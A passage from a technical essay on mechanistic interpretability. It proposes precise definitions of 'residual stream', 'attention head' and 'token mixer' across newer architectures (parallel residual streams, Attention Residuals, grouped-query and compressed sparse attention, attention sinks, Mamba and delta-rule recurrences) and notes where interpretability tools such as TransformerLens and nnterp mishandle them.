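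The equations allow this. Write weights can't be negative, so a single sublayer can't write 4 to one stream and −4 to another, but two sublayers together can. Mixing then leaves the mean at about zero. Where mixing is as weak as in the later layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two values could last for many layers.

How often trained models do this is unknown. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.404 between streams after the first layer, so the streams generally point in somewhat similar directions. But two vectors with 4,096 entries can be similar overall and still have components of opposite sign along one direction.

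### Attention Residuals

An mHC model keeps several running sums. A model with full Attention Residuals keeps none. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, starts from the fact that an ordinary residual stream gives every earlier output a weight of one. In the team's design, each sublayer takes its own weighted average of the earlier outputs instead. With $v_0$ for the token embedding and $v_i$ for the output of sublayer $i$, counting from one, the input to sublayer $l$ is

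$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp\left(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\left(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}$$

where $q_l$ is a vector that the model learns for that sublayer. This is the attention formula applied to earlier depths at one token position, not to earlier tokens. The weights differ between tokens because the outputs do.

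With Attention Residuals, a sublayer's output can have a weight of 0.02 for the next sublayer and 0.5 for one much later. In GPT-2, a sublayer can erase a concept for all later sublayers by adding the opposite vector, but with Attention Residuals, a later sublayer can still read the original vector.

Patching also works differently, because replacing $h_l$ changes the input to sublayer $l$, but sublayer $l+1$ computes its own input from the stored outputs. Replacing what GPT-2 stores in one vector requires replacing all $l$ stored vectors.

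The output layer also takes a weighted average, so a logit still splits into one contribution per source if the weights are held fixed. The logit lens, however, has no obvious input at an intermediate layer. A researcher could apply the output layer's weighting to the outputs computed so far, but the model was not trained to weight an incomplete set.

In a trained model with 16 blocks, the Kimi team found that each sublayer gave the most weight to the output just before it, while the embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout. Attention sublayers drew on a wider range of depths than feed-forward sublayers, so even the two sublayers of one block could receive quite different mixtures of earlier outputs.

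Storing every output is expensive in large training runs, so the team also designed a block variant. It divides the sublayers into groups (the "blocks" of the name) and adds up the outputs within each group. A sublayer then averages over the embedding, the totals of all finished groups, and the partial sum of its own group. For example, the fourth sublayer in group 3 has four sources:

- the embedding
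- the total of group 1
- the total of group 2
- the sum of the first three outputs in group 3

The team's largest model has 54 sublayers in nine groups of six, so it has at most ten sources. Each group has an ordinary running sum, which resets to zero at the group boundary. If the whole network were one group, the design would reduce to a standard residual stream with the embedding kept separate.

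This variant is already in use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses it with groups of eight, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists Attention Residuals among the components of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) computes a separate set of depth weights for each slice of the vector, so even one sublayer's input has no single mixture.

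The name "Attention Residuals" has two meanings. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes the sources as cumulative hidden states, each of which already contains all earlier outputs. The Kimi team defines the sources as separate outputs, as do *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

Luo and colleagues wrote their own implementation because they could not get the original code. In a model with about a billion parameters, their version did worse than ordinary residual connections, with a perplexity of 31.76 against 29.70, while the Kimi team reported improvements at every size it tried. The two groups also used different models and training data, but their results may well conflict because they tested two different architectures under the same name.

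The alternative that Luo and colleagues propose brings the running sum back. Each sublayer reads

$$\hat{h}_l = x_l + \sum_i \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

and adds its output to $x_l$. The model then has a residual stream updated by plain addition, but what a sublayer reads is that stream plus an extra mixture of its own.

### Which vector should have the name

"Residual stream" could refer to all the vectors a model carries forward, to their mean, or to whatever a given sublayer reads. In GPT-2 these are the same vector. They also start out nearly the same when developers convert a trained transformer to mHC. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a conversion in which every stream begins as a copy of the original vector and every sublayer writes equally to all streams. The three definitions diverge only as further training makes the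 streams differ.

| Definition | With four mHC streams | With Attention Residuals | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| full set | all four streams | all stored sources | patching everything at a token; testing whether information is present anywhere |
| mean | nearly a running sum of weighted outputs | equal-weight average of the sources | following how outputs build up with depth |
| sublayer's input | the blend $z$ | the average $h_l$ | explaining or changing what one sublayer does |

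The differences show up in steering. Adding the same vector to all four streams of an mHC model is the closest counterpart to ordinary steering. Each row of the mixing matrix sums to one, so mixing leaves the added vector unchanged in every stream, and each later sublayer receives it multiplied by the sum of that sublayer's read weights. Adding the vector to one sublayer's input directly affects only that sublayer.

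An instruction to add a vector to the mean of the four streams must also specify how much to add to each stream. Adding the vector to all four streams shifts the mean by the same amount as adding four times the vector to stream 0, but a sublayer that mostly reads stream 3 would get the vector in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

The full set is the best choice for the general term, because it comes with a condition that a tool can test. Take two prompts of equal length and copy the full set at one depth, at every token position, from the first run into the second. The model must then give the first run's output. GPT-2's single vector passes this test and so do the four streams of an mHC model. The mean fails, since it doesn't determine the streams, and so does the input of one sublayer in a model with Attention Residuals. (If later layers reuse keys or values from earlier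 ones, those have to be part of the set too.)

A suitable name for the full set is "residual state", which leaves "residual stream" with its established meaning:

| Term | Necessary condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| residual state | passes the copying test | all the models below |
| residual stream | the state is one vector, and every output enters it with weight one | GPT-2, LLaMA, Pythia |
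| rescaled residual stream | the state is one vector, which the model normalizes after each update | BERT, Dory1.0-4B |
| parallel residual streams | the state is several vectors, and each sublayer reads a weighted blend of them | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| source set | the state is the stored outputs or group totals, and each sublayer reads its own average of them | Kimi K3, AliceAI |

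*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* already uses "source set" in this sense. The input of a sublayer needs no new term, but writers have to specify which sublayer they mean.

Under these definitions, if a user requests "the residual stream after layer 10" of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a tool should return an error and prompt for a stream number. Interp-engine's separate hook points already require this choice. A full address would be "stream 2 after the feed-forward sublayer of block 10". Like an attention head's number, a stream's number has meaning only within one trained model, because renumbering the streams and reordering their weights to match doesn't change the output.

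## Defining an attention head

In GPT-2, every attention head has its own weights for queries, keys, values and output, so "head 5" refers to a complete set of weights. In many newer models the heads share some of these weights, so a researcher who changes "head 5" may change several heads at once.

### The parts of a standard head

For a single head, leaving out bias terms,

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

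$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a query vector and $s_{ij}$ is the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$. The attention pattern $A$ has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. The head's output vector for token $i$ is $o_i$.

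Substituting the first line into the second leaves only two products of weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,\hat{x}_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\hat{x}_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

The query-key product determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output product determines what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits. In the milk prompt, a name-mover head at "to" attends to "John" because of its QK circuit and raises the logit for "John" because of its OV circuit. A researcher can test the two circuits separately by patching only the keys or only the values.

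*Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* (McCormick, 2025) interprets the first product directly. It multiplies a token's embedding by the product and compares the result with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary to find which tokens the head attends to. In LLaMA and other models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, the rotation comes between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so the product is different for each distance between two tokens.

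### Heads that share keys and values

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads use the same keys and values. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each layer of these two open models has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The larger model has 36 layers, so it has 2,304 heads if we count query heads and 288 if we count key-value heads.

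Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. If the heads are numbered from zero, query heads 4 to 7 share key-value head 1.

| Intervention | Query heads affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| zero the vector that query head 5 writes | 5 | its contribution disappears |
| zero the queries of query head 5 | 5 | it attends equally to every token it can see |
| zero the values of key-value head 1 | 4, 5, 6 and 7 | all four contributions disappear |
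| zero the keys of key-value head 1 | 4, 5, 6 and 7 | all four attend equally to every token they can see |

"Ablate head 1" could therefore mean removing query head 1 or removing key-value head 1. The two don't overlap, because query head 1 uses key-value head 0. Ablating key-value heads will also tend to produce larger effects per "head", since each ablation disables four attention patterns.

In TransformerLens, `W_Q` has one entry per query head, while `W_K` and `W_V` have one per key-value head. A researcher who computes the query-key product for query head 5 from entry 5 of both `W_Q` and `W_K` gets a combination the model never uses, because key-value head 5 serves query heads 20 to 23. The correct entry of `W_K` is entry 1. The same mistake causes an error for query heads 8 to 31, because `W_K` has no such entries, but for heads 1 to 7 it gives a wrong result without an error.

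When query heads share weights, choosing which positions to attend to is still separate from determining what information to move from them. Query heads 4 to 7 have the same value weights, but each has its own output weights, so they can write different vectors from the same values.

### Keys and values rebuilt from one vector

DeepSeek-V2 introduced another way to save memory, multi-head latent attention. As *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains, it stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Leaving out normalization and a separate part of the keys that encodes position, head $h$ computes

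$$c_j = \hat{x}_j W_D, \qquad k_j^h = c_j W_{UK}^h, \qquad v_j^h = c_j W_{UV}^h$$

where $c_j$ is a single short vector that all the heads share. Each head rebuilds its own keys and values from it. Patching a rebuilt key affects one head, while patching $c_j$ changes the keys and values of every head in the sublayer.

TransformerLens has hooks at each stage of this calculation but doesn't provide `W_Q`, `W_K` or `W_V`, so a researcher has to multiply the weights of the separate steps to get these matrices.

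Whether the rebuilt keys exist at all depends on the program, because

$$q_i^h \cdot \left(c_j W_{UK}^h\right) = \left(q_i^h (W_{UK}^h)^\top\right) \cdot c_j$$

A program that follows the right-hand side transforms the query instead and compares it with $c_j$ directly, which gives the same scores without computing a key. As with the two forms of linear attention, the two programs compute the same function, but one lacks an activation that the other has. A request for "the key of head 5" can therefore work in one implementation of a model and fail in another.

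### When a column stands for several tokens

In the designs so far, every column of the attention pattern is a token. DeepSeek-V4's compressed sparse attention breaks this rule. Going by the equations in DeepSeek's report on V4, a layer works as follows:

1. It computes two candidate vectors for each token, A and B, with 512 numbers each.
2. For every group of four tokens, it builds one entry, a weighted sum of the group's A vectors and the previous group's B vectors.
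3. A small scoring network called the indexer picks the most relevant entries for the current token, up to 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro.
4. Every head compares its own query with the chosen entries, then averages those same entries as values.

Each head also attends to the latest 128 tokens, uncompressed. The alternate layers use heavily compressed attention, which combines each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry and does not use the indexer.

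For the token at position 100,000, a standard head has a row of 100,001 attention weights. A V4-Flash head has 640 in a compressed sparse layer and 909 in a heavily compressed layer.

The columns don't convert back into individual tokens. Entry 10 draws on tokens 36 to 43, and token 41 contributes to both entry 10 and entry 11. Step 2 also uses separate weights for each of the 512 numbers, so the first number in an entry may come mostly from token 36 and the second mostly from token 43. If "After John and Mary" forms one group early in a long document, a weight of 0.6 on its entry doesn't show whether the head is attending to John or Mary.

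This affects definitions that rely on the pattern. For example, if an induction head attends to a token more than 128 positions back, that token has no column of its own. The model may still continue repeated text, but researchers would need a different test to find the heads responsible.

A missing column is also ambiguous. The indexer selects one set of entries for all the heads, so an entry may be absent even though a particular head would have given it a high score. Recording the absent weight as zero has the same drawback as recording zeros for neurons in idle experts. To explain which entries a head attends to, a researcher also has to explain how the indexer selects them.

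Patching is also harder in V4-Flash because one entry serves as both key and value for all 64 heads. Changing an entry therefore alters both where every head attends and what it moves. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to compute the attention pattern from one version of the entries and use it to take a weighted average of the other version.

Prompts of different lengths cause another problem. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that compressed entries are valid only for the preceding text that produced them. If an extra token at the start of a prompt shifts the others by one place, GPT-2 still has a column for each original token, but DeepSeek-V4 has to group them differently.

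In V4-Flash, the attention sublayer's output is still an exact sum of one vector per head, because the two steps that combine the heads' outputs are linear. The model maps the outputs of eight heads at a time to 1,024 numbers, then maps the results from all eight groups to full width.

### Two meanings of "attention sink"

The attention weights in a standard head sum to one even when no token is relevant, and trained heads often put the surplus on the first token. In a 15-billion-parameter model measured by Qiu and colleagues, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer, as cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026). Models come to depend on this pattern. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes models that produced gibberish when software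 dropped the oldest tokens to save memory, and recovered when the software kept the first four tokens.

Some newer models have a sink built in. Gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 add a term with a learned number $b$ for each head to the denominator, as does MiMo-V2-Flash, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026):

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

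Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 1 and 0, and $b = 2$. The tokens get weights of 0.24 and 0.09, and the remaining 0.67 goes to the sink. The sink has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. Without the sink, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

Researchers use "attention sink" for two things. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) uses the term only for the learned denominator, which is part of the architecture. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, use it for unusually high attention to the first position, a behavior that arises in training. Calling the first a "learned sink" and the second a "first-token sink" would distinguish them.

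*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b has first-token sinks, mostly in the middle layers, despite also having learned sinks. The paper's hypothesis is that heads still need the first token because it has a value vector, so attending to it can add a roughly constant vector to the output.

First-token sinks have more than one cause. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace GPT-2's sink to an interaction between the query bias, the first feed-forward sublayer's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key weights. But architectures that lack any one of these also develop sinks. A first-token sink in another model is therefore weak evidence that the model has GPT-2's mechanism.

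A learned sink has the same effect as multiplying a standard head's output by the sum of the weights over real tokens,

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + \exp(b)}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})$$

Programs can apply this factor at different points. Hugging Face notes that its gpt-oss code applies it after the main computation when using one fast implementation of attention. The weights inside that computation then sum to one, but the model's output is the same.

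The missing weight also invalidates some standard shortcuts. TransformerLens can optionally move the bias on the values into the attention output, but with a learned sink, only a fraction of that bias reaches the output (a third in the example), so moving all of it would change the model's predictions. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect in a standard head, but *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that here it takes weight from the sink. For models with sinks, TransformerLens has an option to leave Hugging Face's attention code unchanged.

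Other designs let a head contribute little or nothing to the output while its attention weights still sum to one. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate that depends on the input, and attention to the first token fell to 4.8%. A researcher who looks only at the attention pattern can't tell when such a gate is nearly closed. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the drop in first-token attention, but their models had only about a million parameters, so this is a weak test of an effect found in a model 15,000 times larger.

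### Why nnterp's attention access for gpt-oss is unfinished

Dumas lists access to attention weights in gpt-oss as a work in progress and gives no reason. A learned sink would be enough to cause the problem, because nnterp's loading checks require each row of a pattern to sum to one and, according to nnterp's *Documentation*, the pattern must also have one row and one column per token.

According to Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, the gpt-oss code appends the sink to the scores as an extra column, applies the softmax, and then drops the column. A hook therefore captures either one column too many, if placed before the drop, or rows that sum to less than one, if placed after it. In both cases, gpt-oss fails a check even though nothing is wrong with the model or the hook.

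However, learned sinks can't explain the whole list, because it also includes DBRX, Qwen2-MoE and StableLM, which don't have them. nnterp uses a default function to find attention weights in most architectures and special functions for BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The default may not fit the code of the four unfinished models. The sink is probably an obstacle for gpt-oss, but Dumas may have run into another problem first.

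Dropping the check on sums could lead users into a different mistake. An example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets all attention to the first token to zero, then rescales each row to sum to one. This is reasonable for GPT-2, the model in the example, but in the two-token case above it would raise the second token's weight from 0.09 to 1. Recomputing the softmax without the first token, but with the sink, gives 0.12. It would be better to check that the weights and the sink's share together sum to one, and to keep the sink in the denominator when editing attention.

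### A definition by parts

These designs all have attention heads if we define a head as a unit that has its own queries, uses them to compute one set of weights over positions in the text or groups of positions, and adds its own vector to the sublayer's output. A tool can test the last part of this definition by checking whether the heads' vectors, plus any output bias, sum to that output. Each query head counts as one attention head, so keys and values shared between heads need a separate term, "key-value head". The definition excludes attention over depth, as in Attention Residuals, and does not settle what corresponds to a head in a layer with a recurrent state.

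| Part | Standard | Grouped-query | Latent | Compressed sparse (DeepSeek-V4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queries | own | own | own | own |
| keys | own | shared within a group | own, rebuilt from a shared vector | shared by all heads |
| values | own | shared within a group | own, rebuilt from a shared vector | the same vectors as the keys |
| columns of the pattern | tokens | tokens | tokens | groups of tokens, plus the latest 128 tokens |
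| written vector | own | own | own | own |

A head may not be the best unit of explanation. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes preliminary work on attention superposition, the possibility that a model spreads one attention feature over several heads. A researcher who ablated those heads one at a time might find little effect from any of them.

The next table shows which analyses carry over. It omits learned sinks because any of the four designs can have one. If a head has a learned sink, a researcher shouldn't rescale its edited weights to sum to one.

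| Analysis | Standard | Grouped-query | Latent | Compressed sparse (DeepSeek-V4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove one head by zeroing its written vector | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| patch one head's keys | valid | changes the whole group | valid for rebuilt keys | changes the keys and values of all heads |
| read a weight as attention to one token | valid | valid | valid | valid only for the latest 128 tokens |
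| compute what a head moves from its weights alone | valid | valid with the group's value weights | valid with the rebuilding weights included, if normalization is held fixed | no single matrix, because entries mix tokens |

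## Finding counterparts of attention in recurrent models

Qwen3-Next, a hybrid language model from Alibaba, has 48 layers, but only 12 of them use softmax attention. The other 36, which Raschka describes as recurrent linear attention, keep a running summary of the text in a recurrent state. Layer 10 is one of these recurrent layers, so a researcher who wants to ablate "head 5 of layer 10" can't assume that the layer has attention heads.

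Recurrent layers come mainly from two lines of work, state-space models such as Mamba and linear attention. Both start from the same small calculation.

### Turning a recurrence into attention weights

With one number per token, the calculation is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The decay $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $b_t$ sets how strongly the token writes to the state, and $c_t$ sets how the output reads from it. Mamba computes all three from the input, so they differ from token to token.

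If the state starts at zero, substituting the first equation into itself gives the third output as

$$y_3 = c_3 a_3 a_2 b_1\, x_1 + c_3 a_3 b_2\, x_2 + c_3 b_3\, x_3$$

Every output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad M_{ij} = c_i\,(a_{j+1} \cdots a_i)\, b_j$$

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) calls $M$ a hidden attention matrix. Its rows and columns correspond to those of an attention pattern. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = c = 1$ throughout, the first three rows are

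$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 4, 2 and 1, the recurrence gives states of 4, 4 and 3. The third row of the matrix gives the same final state, since $0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 3$.

That row sums to 1.75. A check that attention rows sum to one, like nnterp's, would reject it even though the calculation is correct. Rescaling the row to pass the check would change the output from 3 to 1.71.

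In real models the state is larger than one number. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) unrolls Mamba-2 in the same way. With a single decay per step, the weight on token $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = (c_i \cdot b_j)\,(a_{j+1} \cdots a_i)\,\Delta_j$$

Here $b_j$ and $c_i$ are vectors, and $\Delta_j$ is a positive step size that controls how strongly token $j$ writes. The dot product looks like an attention score, and *Mamba-3* (2026) explicitly treats $c$ as the query, $b$ as the key and $x$ as the value.

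### What the matrix preserves and what it loses

The matrix shows exactly how much each earlier input contributed to an output of the recurrence in a given run. However, each column corresponds only approximately to a single token, because Mamba first passes its input through a short convolution that mixes each token with a few before it. Column 10, for example, also includes information from the tokens just before position 10.

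The recurrence lacks the competition between tokens that softmax creates. Suppose a softmax head gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, which result in weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A third token with a score of 3 would lower those weights to 0.11 and 0.04. In the recurrence, a new token can lower the weights on earlier tokens only through its decay, which shrinks them all by the same factor if the state has a single decay. Because the weights in a row of a hidden attention matrix need not sum to 1, a weight of 0.8 could be the smallest in its row.

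The weights can also be negative, because $c_i \cdot b_j$ can have either sign. In the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, each number equals the previous one minus the one before that, so predicting the next number takes a weight of 1 on the last input and −1 on the one before it. A softmax head can flip the sign of everything it moves, but not of one token alone. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single softmax head without a feed-forward sublayer smooths such signals too much.

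Mamba-1 has no unit the size of a head. Each head in GPT-2 Small uses one set of attention weights to move 64 numbers. Mamba-1 processes each channel (each entry of its internal vectors) independently, so every channel has its own hidden attention matrix. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* gives the example of Vision-Mamba-Tiny, which has 384 channels per layer, while the vision transformer DeiT-Tiny has 3 heads.

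To get a single picture of a Mamba layer, researchers have to combine its hidden matrices. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note that Mamba has no explicit attention heads, then average the hidden matrices into one matrix per layer. Averaging can hide information when weights have different signs. For example, if two channels use the same token with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the average is zero.

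### When a state-space model is exactly attention

*Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper behind Mamba-2, proves that one kind of state-space model computes the same function as one kind of attention. This result is called state-space duality. With the step sizes included in $B$, both sides equal

$$Y = (L \odot C B^\top)\, X, \qquad L_{ij} = a_{j+1} \cdots a_i \ \text{ for } j \le i$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $L$ is zero above the diagonal.

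The basic result requires the following:

- On the state-space side, a single number $a_t$ multiplies the whole state at each step.
- On the attention side, the weight is a dot product of query and key times a mask. There is no softmax and no division by the sum of the weights.
- Each entry of the mask is a product of the decays between the two tokens. (The technical name for such a mask is 1-semiseparable.)

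If every decay equals one, $L$ is the ordinary causal mask and the model computes linear attention without its normalizing denominator. The theorem does not cover GPT-2's attention because it uses a softmax.

Mamba-1 fails the first condition, since each entry of a channel's state can decay at its own rate. With $n$ counting those entries, the weight becomes

$$M_{ij} = \sum_n c_i^{(n)}\, b_j^{(n)}\, \big(a_{j+1}^{(n)} \cdots a_i^{(n)}\big)$$

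and in general no single mask separates from the dot product. According to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), Hu and colleagues extended the duality to models of this kind with one-number inputs, and worked out when a state-space model has an equivalent with a single mask.

A definition must specify what a key can depend on, because otherwise we can get around the condition. If no decay is zero, we can divide each $b_j$ by the product of all decays up to token $j$, and multiply each $c_i$ by the product up to token $i$. This removes the decays from the mask without changing the weights. But each token's new "key" then depends on every token before it, and with a decay of 0.5, the key at position 20 would be about a million times larger than the original. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* excludes this rewriting by comparing recurrent models only with attention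 whose features come from the token itself.

Later designs can change the mask again. Mamba-3, for example, multiplies the decay mask by a second mask that spreads each input over two steps. A claim of equivalence to attention therefore applies to a particular recurrence, not to the whole Mamba family.

### Models in which later tokens erase earlier ones

Mamba-2 forgets by gradually weakening the information stored in its state. Chugh points out, in an explanation of gated delta networks, that a model using this method can't remove one outdated fact without weakening all the others too.

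Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3-Next, can erase selectively. Raschka places Kimi Linear in the same family, and Ai2's OLMo Hybrid also alternates such layers with attention. The state is a matrix that stores values under keys of length one:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The decay $\alpha_t$ works as before, and the write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The layer follows the delta rule, in which the factor in brackets removes a share $\beta_t$ of what the state already holds under the key $k_t$ before the layer writes the new value $v_t$.

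Suppose a text says only that a door is red and, later, that somebody painted it blue. The layer stores both colors under the same key, with a write strength of 1 for "red", and a later query matches that key exactly. The table gives the weights on the two colors, with no decay unless stated.

| Mechanism | Weight on "red" | Weight on "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| softmax attention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| linear attention without a denominator | 1 | 1 |
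| the same, with a decay of 0.5 between the colors | 0.5 | 1 |
| delta rule, "blue" written at strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| delta rule, "blue" written at strength 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrence still unrolls into a weighted sum, but the weight now includes an erasing factor for every token in between:

$$M_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top \Big[\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\Big]\, q_i$$

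This makes the matrix harder to interpret. For example, a token's key of $(1, 0)$ and a later query of $(0, 1)$ have a dot product of zero. If a token between them has the key $(0.71, 0.71)$ and a write strength of 1, the first token's weight is −0.5, which can't be worked out from its key and the query alone. Patching the middle token's key also changes the weights on tokens before it, which doesn't happen with Mamba-2's keys.

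The erasing factor is missing from the effective attention formula in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*. The documented formula is

$$M_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)\,\beta_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \exp(g_t)$$

where $\exp(g_t)$ is the decay. In the last row of the table, it would give "red" a weight of 1 when the model gives it 0. The documentation does warn that the matrix is approximate, but the reason it gives is that the layer normalizes its queries and keys internally. A reader could easily conclude that the approximation is good whenever their lengths are similar. The layer's actual output is unaffected, because the formula is used only to reconstruct the matrix.

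### How far to stretch "attention head"

Researchers could reasonably call the parallel units of these layers attention heads. Mamba-2 already has heads, and the duality makes its weight matrix exact. The term would let researchers keep familiar phrases such as "the head attends to the subject of the sentence". Some programmers have made this choice. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.attention.recurrent*, for example, puts Gated DeltaNet in a package for attention.

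The same source code, however, describes the layer's operation as "sequence mixing". vLLM builds Qwen3-Next's version on the `MambaBase` class and labels its type `gdn_attention`. Names in code don't help here because programmers classify the same layer as both attention and Mamba.

The previous section's definition of an attention head requires each head to have its own queries. Gated DeltaNet can fail this condition because several value heads can share a query and a key. Each value head still has its own weight matrix because its decay and write strength differ. TransformerLens' hooks for the layer use one head count for queries and keys and another for values, decays and write strengths, so "head 5" of a Gated DeltaNet layer could mean a query-key head or a value head.

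A bigger problem is that readers would draw false conclusions from the term "attention head". An attention weight of 0.8 in GPT-2 means that all other tokens together get 0.2. This is false for Mamba, and in a delta-rule layer a weight of zero may mean that the model stored the token and later erased it. A broader definition would keep only the idea of weights over positions, but researchers would probably still assume the other properties of softmax attention. The vocabulary should therefore reserve "attention head" for softmax attention and use a more general term for the sublayer.

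"Token mixer" is a good candidate for a shared name for attention and its recurrent counterparts, if it means a sublayer whose output at one token can depend on its input at another. A tool can test this by changing the sublayer's input at one token and checking whether its output changes at later ones. Feed-forward sublayers fail the test. TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* already uses the term for Bamba, an IBM model that uses Mamba-2 in some layers and attention in others.

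| Term | Necessary condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| token mixer | output at one token can depend on input at another | all the sublayers below |
| softmax attention | weights are never negative and, with any learned sink, sum to one | GPT-2, LLaMA |
| decaying recurrence | the state loses old content only through decay | Mamba-1, Mamba-2 |
| delta-rule recurrence | a token can erase what the state holds under its key | most layers of Qwen3-Next |

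Writers can still call a parallel unit of a recurrent layer a "head", rather than an "attention head", as long as they say whether it is a query-key head or a value head. "Hidden attention" is a useful name for the matrix if readers know that its rows needn't sum to one.

### Where the recurrent state belongs

A recurrent state has no counterpart in GPT-2. The nearest equivalent is the full set of keys and values that an attention sublayer stores for earlier tokens, but that set grows with the text. NewReleases' *New Model additions* describes a cache for OLMo Hybrid that has to hold keys and values for the attention layers and a recurrent state for the others.

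The state also doesn't fit into a list of per-token hook points. `blocks.5.hook_out` returns the block's output as one vector per token. The recurrent state after token 40 can contain information from all 40 tokens, and the layer passes it on to token 41. The state is therefore identified by a layer, a head and a boundary between two tokens.

This difference affects patching. If a researcher replaces the layer's input at token 40, its state still holds what the first 39 tokens wrote. Replacing the state after token 40 replaces everything the recurrence has kept from the text so far. This suggests a test for the term. If a researcher copies the state at one boundary from one run into another, and then gives the layer the same inputs as in the first run, its later outputs must match those of the first run. Mamba passes only if the copy includes the last few inputs to the convolution, which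 Hugging Face's code stores separately.

(The copying test for a residual state is similar, but a residual state carries information from layer to layer, and a recurrent state carries it from token to token within one layer.)

Recording every state takes a lot of memory. If keys and values have 128 entries each, one head's state has 16,384 numbers, so saving it after each of 1,000 tokens takes about 16 million numbers per head. The running program may also never compute most of these states. The attention form of Mamba-2, like that of linear attention, produces its outputs without them, and programs that process a prompt in chunks need the state only at chunk boundaries.

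SemanticDiff's *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* describes a bug in Hugging Face's code for Qwen3.5 that made the recurrent layers silently ignore their saved state and start again from zero if the next call contained more than one token. If a researcher saved the state after a long prompt and then ran the next 16 tokens in one call, the attention layers would still have access to the prompt, but the recurrent layers would not. The hook names and array sizes would all be correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. A reference to an activation in a recurrent layer should therefore specify which state the run started from.

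### Mamba in TransformerLens

The TransformerLens developers label their adapters for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 experimental. Mamba adds its output to a residual stream, so the names `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` still apply. The developers deliberately left out the names for attention, feed-forward sublayers and $x_{\text{mid}}$, and instead added `hook_mixer_in` and `hook_mixer_out`, which fit the idea of a token mixer well.

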